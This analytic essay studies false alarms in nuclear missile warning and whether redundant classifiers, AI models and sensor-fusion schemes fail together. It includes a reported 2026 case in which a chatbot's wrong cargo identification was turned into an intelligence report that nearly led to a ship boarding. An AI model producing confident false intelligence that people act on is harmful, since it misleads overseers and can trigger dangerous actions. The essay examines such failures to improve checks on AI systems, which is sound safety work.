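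An earlier, hastier fix had failed. After the 3 June alarm, engineers installed a program change meant to recognise the error if it returned. On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to reproduce the fault. It reappeared, the change did not immediately identify it, and bomber crews started their engines again. GAO lists this as another threat assessment conference. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo from the same day, places it below that level, which agrees with Hart and Goldwater's list.

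Officials also disagreed about the danger. Hart and Goldwater rejected any suggestion that the United States had come close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the false data correctly. In a memo that Time quotes, Brown assured Carter that there was "no chance" of any irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. But GAO officials testified in 1985 that false warnings had brought US forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Part of this disagreement may be about what counts as a reaction. The bomber crews did react prematurely by starting their engines, but that is easy to reverse.

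The senators were also concerned about a missed attack, and asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that came just after stray data. A direct sensor feed would also help in that case, because officers who had stopped trusting NORAD's messages would still have another source.

Sources disagree even about the date of the best-known story from this period, which gave the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) its title. A military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, and told him that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski reportedly came within a minute of calling the President to recommend retaliation. IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) dates the assistant's call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), in a nearly identical text, dates it to 3 June 1980.

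The hour of Brzezinski's warning fits the June alarm, which began at 2.26 a.m., but UPI places the November alarm at 3 a.m. The figure of 2,200 also fits June, because a chip that replaced zeros with twos could have produced it. If the warning came in June, Brzezinski received it about half an hour after the alarm began, even though the command posts had rejected the data within minutes.

Some false alarms reach the public without any sensor reporting an attack. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent residents a missile warning during a shift-change drill and withdrew it 38 minutes later, after a real intercontinental missile would have landed. In February 2023, Russian radio stations broadcast false missile warnings in several cities, and Russia's emergency ministry blamed a cyberattack on a satellite operator. A classifier in the missile warning system could not have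 stopped either false alarm.

### Real objects, wrongly interpreted: 1995

On 25 January 1995, NASA and Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Research launches from the island were common, but this rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, had an unusual configuration. Forden and colleagues found that it happened to resemble an American Trident submarine missile in several ways. The third stage burned out below the radar horizon, then coasted into view, trailing the rocket much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage matched the speed and altitude of a Trident during its second-stage flight, and the nosecone came off at a similar height and speed. Forden and colleagues think these signs almost certainly led the radar computers, as programmed, to raise an alarm.

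The rocket was flying away from Russia, but its path crossed the route from the main US missile fields to Moscow. A single Trident missile there could have released several warheads to explode at high altitude and blind the Russian radars before a larger attack. So Petrov's reasoning that nobody attacks with so few missiles would have been much less reassuring in 1995.

Two isolated classifiers reading the radar data could easily both have returned "attack", because the track resembled a Trident's. Infrared confirmation of the launch would not have helped, since the rocket was real. A program with the flight profile of a Black Brant XII might have distinguished it from a Trident. Getting the advance notice of the launch to the radar crews would have been simpler.

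The satellites helped by showing no launches from American missile fields, since a blinding shot made little sense without an attack to follow it. Forden and colleagues infer that this persuaded the Russian leaders that the rocket was probably harmless. A rule requiring "attack" verdicts from both satellites and radar would have stopped this false alarm, but because the satellites did not cover all of the oceans, it could also have blocked a true warning of a submarine attack.

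The doubt also lasted too long. Russian leaders, with President Yeltsin directly involved, reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. In a real attack, that could have been the whole warning time, because submarine missiles from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after the radars first detected them. Russian experts have cited the incident as proof that their warning system works, and it did avoid a false launch.

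On 3 October 1979, an American radar at Mount Hebo detected a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and generated a false launch and impact report. Infrared data would have been more useful against this false alarm. A second program reading the same radar data would have received the same misleading track.

### A false report about a Chinese ship: 2026

A recent case outside missile warning shows how far an operation can go on the output of a single machine source when the check comes late. CNN first reported it on 18 September 2026, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). That spring, during the war with Iran, a US special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified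 the cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and circulated it.

According to Lillis and Cohen, the military planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board it, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report and discovered how the analyst had produced it. CNN could not learn what the cargo really was, and neither the Pentagon nor the command involved responded to its questions.

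Four anonymous sources described the episode, so it is fairly likely that the military came close to intercepting the ship. Only one of them said the report "almost started a war". *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) argues that the incident could have led to human extinction, but that would have required many more steps after a boarding. Three senators have asked inspectors general to investigate. *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened.

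The analyst's second use of AI only put the chatbot's mistake into the kind of document that military officials are used to trusting, much as the line checks of 1980 put random numbers into the format of an attack warning. A person who went back to the manifest could have provided a real second source, and ships move slowly enough to allow time for that. A second chatbot might also have caught the error if it had examined the original intelligence without seeing the first one's answer. But a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff", so two chatbots with different names could easily have run on the same model.

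## Why separately trained classifiers make the same mistakes

Two classifiers can make the same mistakes even if separate teams trained them from scratch and they share no code. A classifier learns its rules from examples, and the two teams may have used much the same examples.

### Errors on unfamiliar events

Training a classifier adjusts a boundary until most examples labelled "attack" lie on one side and most labelled "no attack" lie on the other. Suppose, for simplicity, that the classifier uses only an event's brightness and duration. The harmless examples are mostly glints and electronic noise, which are dim or brief, and the attack examples are bright and long. A gas pipeline fire is also bright and long, and no harmless example in the archive resembles it, so almost any boundary that fits the examples puts it on the attack side. A second team training a different algorithm on the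 same examples would get a boundary of a different shape, but it would probably put the fire on the attack side too.

A classifier usually doesn't indicate when an event is unlike those it was trained on. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) point out that most neural networks have no "don't know" output, so a network trained on handwritten digits returns a digit even when the picture shows something else. They tried adding such an output by rejecting any answer whose score was close to the runner-up's, but this removed only a few errors and left more images undecided. This test catches events near the boundary between classes, but the pipeline fire could lie far from that boundary, on the wrong side, and get a high score.

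According to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that set policy on autonomous weapons, asked in a public debate in January 2025, "What is the training data set that we would use for nuclear war?" He added, "Thankfully, we don't have one." He was particularly worried about a system that performs well in peacetime, earns people's trust and then fails in a crisis unlike anything in its training data. His opponent, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro, argued that AI could recognise patterns and work out flight paths faster, which would leave the President more time.

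Both may be right, but about different tasks. Satellites have recorded many real missile launches but no nuclear missile attack, so a program can learn from real examples how to recognise a missile or calculate its path, but not how to judge whether a group of missiles is a nuclear attack.

### What separate teams have in common

Two contractors building classifiers for the same satellites would probably have to train them on the same archive, since only the military has the records. If an analyst mislabelled a reflection as a missile, both classifiers would learn from that error. Dividing the archive would give each contractor different records, but the same analysts would have labelled all of them, so both classifiers could still learn the analysts' habits.

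The teams may also get their examples of attacks from the same simulator. If it gives a missile's exhaust the wrong brightness, both classifiers may miss a real missile. A shared simulator can also cause false alarms. For instance, if its tracks are smoother than recorded ones, both classifiers could learn that a smooth track means an attack. Both could then raise an alarm over a harmless rocket that the sensor recorded with unusually little noise.

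Third, the classifiers may share a pretrained network, which someone else has trained on a large general dataset and each team adapts to its own task. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, show why this matters. Suppose, for illustration, that one pretrained network in ten causes classifiers built on it to misjudge a certain reflection half of the time, and that the other nine cause no such errors. Each classifier then has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging the reflection. If two teams pick their networks separately, the probability that both classifiers misjudge it is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. If they use the same network, the probability is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5 per cent, ten times as high. The two probabilities are equal only if every available network is equally prone to the error.

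### When nobody's data contain the event

Cohen and colleagues use the term "conjunctive error" for the case in which every one of several classifiers misjudges the same input. Let *q* be the probability that a classifier misjudges a particular input after training on a random sample of data. If *t* classifiers learn from *t* separate samples, the probability that all of them misjudge it is

*q*^*t*.

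With *q* at 5 per cent, that is one in 400 for two classifiers and one in 8,000 for three. The probability falls exponentially as classifiers are added, as in the earlier calculations with independent systems, but it applies to the outcome of training, not to each day's operation. Once trained, a classifier of the usual kind always gives the same answer to the same input, so a pair that has learned to misjudge a certain kind of event may raise a joint false alarm whenever it occurs.

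If the classifiers all learn from one sample, whether they make the same mistakes depends on why they err. Training often involves random choices, such as a neural network's starting values, and an error caused by an unlucky start may disappear if another team trains on the same data with a different one. Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on shared errors for training methods whose answers rarely change when only the sample changes. Let *ρ* be the probability that training on two samples with the same random choices gives different answers on the input. For most samples, the probability that *k* classifiers all err is then at most (2*q* + √*ρ*)^*k*. With *q* at 5 per cent and *ρ* at 1 per cent, the limit for three classifiers is 0.8 per cent, which is far higher than with separate samples, and it may fail for up to a tenth of samples.

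Neither approach helps if the error comes from a gap in everyone's data. To prove this, Cohen and colleagues imagine a large set of possible inputs, exactly one of which is positive, and nobody knows which one. If the training sample leaves that input out, the classifiers see only negative examples. A classifier that is accurate overall can call only a few of the unseen inputs positive, so even several classifiers together flag only a small fraction of them. At least half of the time, all of the classifiers miss the positive input.

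If the rare case makes up a share *p* of all events, a sample of *N* events contains no example of it with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. In this construction, getting the conjunctive error below a target *γ* requires more data than ordinary accuracy does, by a factor proportional to log(1/*γ*). Where the theorem applies, adding classifiers does not reduce the amount of data needed.

The theorem concerns missed positives, but swapping the labels gives the corresponding result for false alarms. If nearly everything with a certain appearance is a missile, and the training data contain no example of a rare harmless event that looks the same, accurate classifiers will all tend to label that event a missile. They would probably label an equally rare harmless event "no attack" if it looked like ordinary clutter, because that is the usual label for events with that appearance. The Norwegian research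 rocket of 1995 is the kind of event to worry about, because it flew so much like a Trident missile.

If such an event happens once in ten years on average, an archive covering ten years has a 37 per cent chance of not containing it. Reducing that chance to one in a thousand would take 69 years of records. Dividing the archive between two teams would not change this risk, because both parts lack the event exactly when the whole archive does. Giving each team the records of a different sensor for the same ten years would not help either if the event did not happen in that time. Useful additional data would have to come from other periods, other countries or simulations of harmless events, and somebody must think of an event before it can be simulated.

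Dividing the data does help against errors caused by chance peculiarities of a sample. Cohen and colleagues draw on an earlier result that applies when classifiers fit their training data perfectly. Two classifiers trained on separate halves of the data, with *n* examples each, err together at a rate of at most about *d*/*n*, where *d* measures how complex the permitted rules are. The corresponding limit for one classifier trained on all the data is (*d*/*n*) × log(*n*/*d*), so dividing the data improves the guarantee only by a factor of log(*n*/*d*).

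Training classifiers on separate data can reduce accuracy only slightly when examples are plentiful. Doran and Reif trained two copies of a network on separate halves of 60,000 digit images. The copies recognised 99.42 and 99.56 per cent of new images, compared with 99.58 per cent for a network trained on the full set. They did not report whether splitting the data reduced the number of mistakes the copies shared. In missile warning, the examples that matter are scarce, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that using several models gives "false security" on hard inputs unless the models have genuinely independent streams of data.

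### What language models show

The largest comparisons of separately trained systems use language models, because there are so many of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, it measures how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On HELM, where each question has three wrong answers, the average was 60 per cent, against 33 per cent by chance. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent by chance.

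Models agreed more when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. Accurate models also made more similar mistakes than weak ones, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection. Buying both would in effect provide only one independent source.

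These percentages do not apply to warning classifiers, which have only two possible verdicts and so always agree when both are wrong. The important quantity is how often both are wrong, which this measure excludes by design.

A hiring simulation in the same study comes closer. Twenty employers each picked one of 20 language models at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. If the models' rankings had been unrelated, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview, but around 20 per cent received none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and some employers had picked the same model, so shared error does not explain the whole gap.

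In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all since superseded, to forecast the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions. The error on each question was the forecast probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Leaving out 154 questions whose outcomes were probably in the models' training data barely changed the average correlation. All three models also leaned towards "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points. Spiro concludes that the three amount to "a single oracle with noise", and suggests overlapping training text, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as causes, but did not test them.

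That conclusion is too strong, because part of the correlation comes from the way Spiro measures error. The same outcome enters both models' errors. Two forecasters could guess at random, independently of each other, with guesses that average 50 per cent and have a standard deviation of 20 points. If half the questions turned out "yes", their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions. The results do show that all three models tended to make large errors on the same questions, but they don't establish that shared training was the reason.

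Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object more generally that models can agree "too much" only relative to a baseline, which the analyst chooses. Kim and colleagues did not account for some questions being harder than others. When Jo and colleagues added an estimate of each question's difficulty, most of the excess agreement on HELM disappeared, and in some cases agreement fell slightly below the baseline. Some excess agreement remained on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where models clustered by developer. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

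Whether classifiers appear to err independently also depends on which ones an analyst includes. Jo and colleagues trained 57 classifiers to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine the votes of many simple decision trees. The forests seemed to err independently when analysed on their own, because the calculation treated every case they all got wrong as a hard case. Adding other kinds of classifiers, which got some of those cases right, revealed the forests' shared errors. Comparing only two similar warning classifiers could mislead an inspector in the same way.

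The choice of baseline does not change the number of joint false alarms under a two-confirmation rule, but it does affect the remedy. If sunlit clouds are hard for every program, two programs that misjudge them cause as many joint false alarms as two that learned the same error from one archive. Hiring a different contractor may remove errors that come from shared training, but it won't help when the sensor's signal is ambiguous to any program.

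It is hard to say whether warning classifiers would share more or fewer mistakes than language models do. They are much narrower, and teams can train them from scratch on data they choose, which should reduce the overlap. But language-model developers can draw on most of the internet, while two warning contractors may have to train on the same archive.

### Classifiers that read sensors and images

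An older physics study is closer to the problem. The detectors of LIGO, an American gravitational-wave observatory, pick up "glitches", brief disturbances that can look like real signals. *Application of machine learning algorithms to the study of noise artifacts* (Biswas, Blackburn and colleagues, 2013) describes three classifiers trained to recognise glitches from as many as 250 channels that monitor the instrument and its surroundings. The classifiers used very different mathematics (a neural network, a support vector machine and a random forest) but learned from the same examples. The study compared them at thresholds where each wrongly removed 1 per cent of clean data.

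In data from 2010, the three classifiers each caught about 56 per cent of the glitches, and 91.3 per cent of the glitches caught by at least one were caught by all three. In data from 2005, that overlap was 78.4 per cent. A simpler existing method, which ranks the channels by how strongly their disturbances coincide with glitches, also found mostly the same glitches. Combining the three classifiers' scores improved detection by a few per cent at most. Biswas and colleagues concluded that the classifiers had extracted nearly all the useful information in the channels, and that further progress would require new information rather than better algorithms.

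The classifiers overlapped much less on the clean data that they wrongly removed. These removals correspond to false alarms, so this seems to favour an agreement rule. Biswas and colleagues report that the wrongly removed samples were spread almost evenly over the seven possible combinations of classifiers. They take this as a sign that the classifiers erred nearly independently, or at least that their decisions were much less closely connected than on glitches.

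The numbers fit only the weaker reading. If the spread was exactly even, each classifier shared half of its wrong removals with any given partner. Independent classifiers that each err on 1 per cent of clean samples would share only one in a hundred. Requiring two of the actual classifiers to agree would therefore have halved the wrong removals instead of cutting them a hundredfold. The clean samples were also random moments without a glitch, not events chosen because they resembled one.

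Doran and Reif tested a two-out-of-two rule directly on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. They trained simple networks and convolutional networks, which are better suited to images, all on the same 60,000 examples. The networks in each matched pair below differed only in the precision of their internal signals.

| Pair | Errors by each network | Same wrong answer from both | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
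| Two simple networks | 160 and 151 | 112 | 73 |
| Two convolutional networks | 42 and 49 | 21 | 46 |
| One of each | 160 and 42 | 19 | 158 |

A buyer would start from the better network, which made 42 errors alone. Pairing it with the very different, simple network cut these to 19, and pairing it with a near twin cut them to 21. The different partner thus removed only two more errors than the near twin, and it caused more than three times as many disagreements. In a warning system, some of those disagreements would be true warnings that one classifier had blocked. The gain was much larger relative to the simple network, which made 160 errors alone. Still, if the mixed pair had erred independently, it would have shared fewer than one error instead of 19.

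Two networks classifying ten digits can both be wrong and still disagree. If the only choices had been "attack" and "no attack", they would have made the same error in those cases too.

### Several programs written by AI

Rule-based classifiers do not learn from sensor data, but those that AI agents write may still resemble each other because the agents have learned from similar text. Ron and colleagues gave such agents the anti-missile task from the Knight and Leveson experiment. On each of 419 tests, at least two of the Python versions failed. The counts for Rust and Pascal were also 419. Only 429 tests had joint failures overall, so the joint failures in each language must have fallen on almost the same tests.

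Majority voting removed the faults unique to individual versions but not the shared one. The worst of the 17,296 possible groups of three still failed 419 times. Of the single versions, 56 per cent never failed, compared with 68 per cent of the groups. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that writing several versions with AI agents is useful. That is fair for average reliability, but the result is less reassuring for nuclear warning, where a fault that survives the vote would cause a false alarm.

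Changing the supplier helped a little. Among pairs of faulty versions from the same agent system, 34 of 52 (65 per cent) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs (55 per cent) from different systems. None of the 11 accepted versions from OpenAI's Codex failed.

Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty AI-written programs by hand and found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. In one task, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different ways, but most had taken the same misguided shortcut. Two programs can therefore look independent on a set of test inputs and still share a fault that another input would expose in both.

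Nogueira and colleagues also found that strong models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, whereas Kim and colleagues found that accurate models made more similar mistakes. The studies used different measures. Nogueira and colleagues counted how often programs failed the same tests, while Kim and colleagues counted how often models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The first measure is the relevant one for a classifier with two outputs, though Nogueira and colleagues applied it to programming problems, not sensor data.

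Even the best combination had limits. Voting groups drawn from the most reliable pair of models solved 97 per cent of problems completely, while programs from one of those two models solved 98 per cent on their own. (Both figures exclude programs that failed a basic check.)

### Making classifiers differ

A government that wants two classifiers to err on different events can make them differ in several ways, each of which removes a different kind of shared error.

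| What differs | Shared errors it can remove | Shared errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Those due to one sensor's physics or position, such as a glint | A harmless rocket that looks threatening to both |
| Training data | Wrong labels and chance gaps in one archive | Events missing from both archives |
| Methods | Quirks of one algorithm | Ambiguous signals and gaps in shared data |
| Teams | One team's slips and design choices | Mistakes that most teams would make, and faults in a shared specification |
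| One trained, one rule-based | Errors learned from bad or missing examples | Events that the rule writers did not foresee either |

Using different sensors probably helps the most, because they add information that no algorithm can extract from the first sensor's data. The LIGO results give some support for this, although they concern glitch detection. The benefit depends on each classifier receiving its own sensor's data rather than a merged stream.

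Using different methods or different teams seems less effective at preventing shared errors. The studies of digit networks, LIGO classifiers and AI-written programs each varied the method, programming language or supplier but kept the data or specification the same, and all found many shared errors. It may be worth giving each team a separately written specification, but this seems to be untried. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment by Ron and colleagues, says people often suspect that a common specification causes common faults, but its author knows of no published study on the question.

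The case for pairing a trained classifier with a rule-based one rests more on reasoning than on experiment. A rule-based classifier can use facts without learning them from examples, such as the position of the sun or the published date of a research launch. Its gaps come from what its writers failed to consider, while the trained classifier's come from what is missing from the archive. There is no strong reason to expect these gaps to coincide, though they will for a truly new event. The pairing also loses much of its value if the rule-based program labeled the archive. The simpler method at LIGO found the same glitches as the trained classifiers when given the same channels, which is another reason for caution.

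Developers could also train classifiers to make different mistakes. Cohen and colleagues propose research on training methods that penalise shared errors. Applying such a penalty requires comparing the classifiers' errors during training, which conflicts with keeping the teams apart. A government could instead let the teams work separately, test all the finished classifiers on records that none of them has seen, and choose the pair with the fewest shared errors. Results from Nogueira and colleagues suggest that this is worth doing. When three programs came from the two models whose failures were least alike, voting among them achieved 59 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 43 per cent on average.

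Both approaches work only on errors that appear in the records, so they miss harmless events that nobody has recorded. To cover those events, the government would have to search old archives, ask allies for records and simulate whatever its experts can imagine. A two-out-of-two rule prevents a false alarm as long as one classifier has learned that the event is harmless. Preventing joint false alarms therefore depends more on the range of events that the two sets of training data cover between them than on whether each set is complete.

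## Separate verdicts or pooled data

Training classifiers on different records makes them less likely to learn the same mistakes, but they could still pass mistakes to each other once they are running. Banning communication between them prevents this, but it also denies each classifier measurements that might have settled whether an attack was under way. The usual alternative is data fusion, in which one program combines measurements from several sensors into a single verdict. Fusion detects more attacks when every sensor works properly, but a single faulty sensor may be enough to cause a false alarm.

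### Four levels of isolation

Two classifiers can be isolated at four levels, each of which stops a different kind of error from spreading.

| Level | What isolation rules out | Example of an error it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Using the other sensor's readings | A glint that only the satellite records |
| Processing | Sharing computers, tracks or other partial results | Two objects wrongly joined into one track |
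| Intermediate alerts | Sending a cue before the other has finished | A false satellite report that leads the radar to accept a weak echo |
| Final verdict | Learning the other's verdict before returning one's own | A wrong verdict that the second classifier copies |

Classifiers that are isolated at one level may not be isolated at another. Two programs on separate computers that read the same infrared feed are isolated in processing but not in measurements. Fusion by definition combines measurements, so they are no longer isolated.

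An agreement rule still needs one link from each classifier to the component that compares the verdicts. That link can be one-way, so that no information returns to the classifier. The ban on sharing intermediate alerts between classifiers must also cover people, because an officer who tells the radar crew what the satellite has reported has shared such an alert.

### A worked example

Suppose that two sensors each produce one reading a day. On quiet days the readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a variance of 1, and an attack moves the centre to 4. The two sensors' noise is independent, and the designers allow a total false-alarm probability of one in a million per day. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

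Pooling adds the two readings. An attack raises the sum by 8, while the standard deviation of the noise grows only from 1 to 1.41, because the sensors' random errors partly cancel. To meet the false-alarm limit, the system can raise an alarm only when the sum exceeds 6.72, which happens in 82 per cent of attacks.

If the sensors instead return separate verdicts and both must be "attack", each can have a false-alarm probability of one in a thousand while the pair stays at one in a million. Each threshold is then 3.09, and both readings exceed it in 67 per cent of attacks. This is 15 percentage points lower than with pooled data, but still far better than a single sensor held to the one-in-a-million limit, which would detect only 23 per cent.

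Most of the lost attacks produce one strong reading and one moderate one. Readings of 5 and 2.5 add up to 7.5, enough for a pooled alarm, but the second sensor on its own would return "no attack".

Suppose one sensor sticks at 8 when there is no attack. The sum exceeds 6.72 unless the working sensor's reading falls below −1.28, so pooling raises a false alarm about 90 per cent of the time. With separate verdicts, the working sensor must also exceed 3.09 to cause a false alarm, which happens about 0.1 per cent of the time.

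The false-alarm rate from pooling depends on how extreme the faulty reading is. If the sensor sticks at 4, a typical reading for an attack, pooling produces a false alarm only 0.3 per cent of the time. A faulty reading can raise the pooled sum without limit, but it counts as only one "attack" verdict under an agreement rule.

Even rare faults can make pooling worse than separate verdicts. If one of the two sensors sticks at 8 on one day in 10,000, pooling produces a false alarm about every 30 years and separate verdicts produce one about every 2,500 years. Designers could raise the thresholds to bring the total false-alarm rate, including faults, back to one in a million per day. Pooling would then detect only 5 per cent of attacks, compared with 66 per cent for separate verdicts.

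### Making fusion tolerate a bad sensor

Adding two sensors' readings treats 8 and 0 the same as 4 and 4. This is correct if bell-curve noise is the only source of error, in which case either pair is nearly nine million times more likely in an attack than on a quiet day. But if each sensor also has one chance in 10,000 of sticking at a random value between 0 and 10, readings of 8 and 0 are about 200 times more likely on a quiet day than in an attack. Readings of 4 and 4 still point strongly to an attack.

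A fusion program can allow for this by requiring each reading to exceed a minimum and their sum to be high enough. In the table below, every rule has a false-alarm probability of one in a million per day when both sensors work. The last column assumes that one sensor sticks at 8 on one day in 10,000.

| Rule | Attacks detected | False alarm if one sensor sticks at 8 | Average time between false alarms |
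|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 82% | 90% | 30 years |
| Pooled, each reading above 2 | 81% | 2.3% | 830 years |
| Pooled, each reading above 2.5 | 79% | 0.6% | 1,700 years |
| Separate verdicts, both "attack" | 67% | 0.1% | 2,500 years |

A minimum of 2 removes most of the danger and lowers detection by less than one percentage point. Reducing it to 0.1 per cent would take a minimum of 3.09, which makes the rule the same as requiring two separate verdicts. If the false-alarm limit must also cover faults, a minimum of 2.75 detects about 74 per cent of attacks, more than either simple pooling or separate verdicts.

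This is a strong argument for robust fusion, but the table leaves out two of its weaknesses. Under a minimum rule, one sensor stuck at 0 blocks every true warning. (Simple pooling would then detect only 0.3 per cent of attacks, unless the program knew that the sensor had failed.) One program also usually calculates both the sum and the minimum. A fault in that program could raise a false alarm whatever the sensors recorded, so a robust fusion rule does not replace a second classifier, even though it protects against a bad sensor.

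The designers must also anticipate the kinds of fault that could occur. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) describes methods that give less weight to a sensor that may be jammed or defective, even when nobody knows how likely that is. But an adversary might choose a fault that the designers did not expect. *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture* (Falcone, 2019) cites an experiment in which an image-recognition network labelled a picture of static as a lion with more than 99 per cent confidence. If a trained fusion program had a similar weakness, tampering with one feed alone might produce a confident false alarm.

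### What detection theory shows

The mathematics of combining separate verdicts goes back to *Detection with Distributed Sensors* (Tenney and Sandell, 1981), which extended classical detection theory to sensors in different places. The practical motive was distributed radar at a time when sending data was expensive, according to *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications* (Chamberland and Veeravalli, 2007). The theory therefore mostly treats separate verdicts as a way to reduce communication, not as protection against shared errors.

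On those terms, pooling the data can never do worse than combining separate verdicts, because a program that has every reading could compute those verdicts and combine them by the same rule. Viswanathan and Varshney accept that separate processing loses performance, but note that the loss can be small if each sensor processes its data optimally.

When the readings are conditionally independent, the best way for each sensor to reach a verdict is a likelihood ratio test. The sensor compares how probable its reading would be in an attack with how probable it would be without one, and returns "attack" if the ratio exceeds a threshold. The best threshold for each sensor depends on the others, so designers must choose them together. They must also choose a rule for combining the verdicts. There are 168 possible rules for four sensors and 7,581 for five, even counting only those in which an extra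 "attack" verdict never cancels an alarm.

Without conditional independence, a simple threshold on this ratio may no longer be best, and the general problem becomes intractable. Tsitsiklis, in *Decentralized Detection*, points out that independence fails when the sensors share noise or when the signal is unknown. The second case matters for missile warning because nobody knows in advance how bright an enemy's missiles will be. If they are unusually faint, two infrared sensors may both miss them.

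#### Passing on the first verdict

Viswanathan and Varshney also examine partly isolated sensors, where the first sends its verdict to the second, which makes the final decision. They prove that the best such arrangement is at least as good as the best rule for combining two isolated verdicts, because the second sensor could always form its own verdict first and then apply the combining rule itself.

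In the worked example, setting the second sensor's threshold according to the first sensor's verdict raises detection from 67 to about 69 per cent. The second sensor needs a reading above about 3.0 if the first has returned "attack", and above 5.2 if it has not. Detection improves because a very strong second reading can now trigger an alarm even when the first sensor has not returned "attack". But this also means that a second sensor stuck at 8 raises a false alarm every time. The gain of two percentage points is too small to justify losing the first sensor's ability to block such alarms.

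In "parleying", which Viswanathan and Varshney also describe, sensors exchange tentative verdicts and revise them until they all agree. This can improve the final decision, but the agreement no longer counts as a second confirmation, because one sensor may have changed its verdict only in response to the other's.

#### Verdicts that are not really verdicts

Tsitsiklis warns against reading a sensor's message as its own judgement. If designers tune the sensors only to make the combined decision as accurate as possible, the individual messages may be very poor verdicts. An officer who received only one of the two messages could easily misread it.

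Penalising joint errors doesn't necessarily make a pair of sensors more useful. In an example that Tsitsiklis takes from Tenney and Sandell, the penalty is 0 if both verdicts are correct, 1 if one is wrong, and more than 2 if both are wrong. If the penalty for two wrong verdicts is large enough, making one sensor lenient and the other strict lowers the expected penalty. In the extreme case, one always returns "attack" and the other always returns "no attack", so they are never both wrong but provide no information about whether an attack is under way. A government that tests pairs of classifiers for shared errors must therefore also test how often both are right.

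### The case for fusion and NORAD's Pathfinder

Fusion reduces random noise, but it is also faster and copes better with a lost sensor. If the noise is independent, two equally good sensors together gather as much evidence in one minute as either would alone in two. An agreement rule has to wait for the slower of the two verdicts. If a sensor is known to have failed, a fusion program can also continue with the rest. This helps little with only two sensors, since losing one in the example cuts detection from 82 to 23 per cent at the same false-alarm limit. In a network of hundreds, losing one would make very little difference.

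NORAD's Pathfinder network has more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Host's *US Air Force contracts Kinetica for NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder data fusion effort* reports that it takes in raw radar data. It therefore pools measurements rather than verdicts. The data include returns that radars normally discard as clutter to avoid confusing the operator, according to Defense Daily's *NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder Algorithms Used in Middle East for Target Identification*.

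NORAD tried Pathfinder on records from a day in 2015 when a gyrocopter, a very small aircraft, landed in Washington. General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, said that no single system had fully detected it at the time but that Pathfinder found it easily in the combined data (Air Force Times, *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats*, 2021). A rule requiring separate systems to agree would not have helped, because there were no clear separate detections to compare.

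The demonstration shows less about false alarms. NORAD's staff already knew the gyrocopter was there, and Air Force Times does not report how many birds or balloons Pathfinder would have flagged on an ordinary day. That number matters because there is so much extra data. GovCIO Media's *AI Helps USNORTHCOM Mission with Rapid Distribution of Data* quotes VanHerck as saying that his command had previously used only 2 per cent of the data from radars across Canada and Alaska. Using all of it means examining 50 times as much, so the error rate would have to fall fiftyfold just to keep the number of false alarms the same. The additional data also include the returns that radars used to reject.

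Pathfinder also saves time. The head of the Defense Innovation Unit, which helped develop it, said that operators had about 12 minutes to decide whether an attack was coming through North American airspace, and that Pathfinder had cut minutes off the process.

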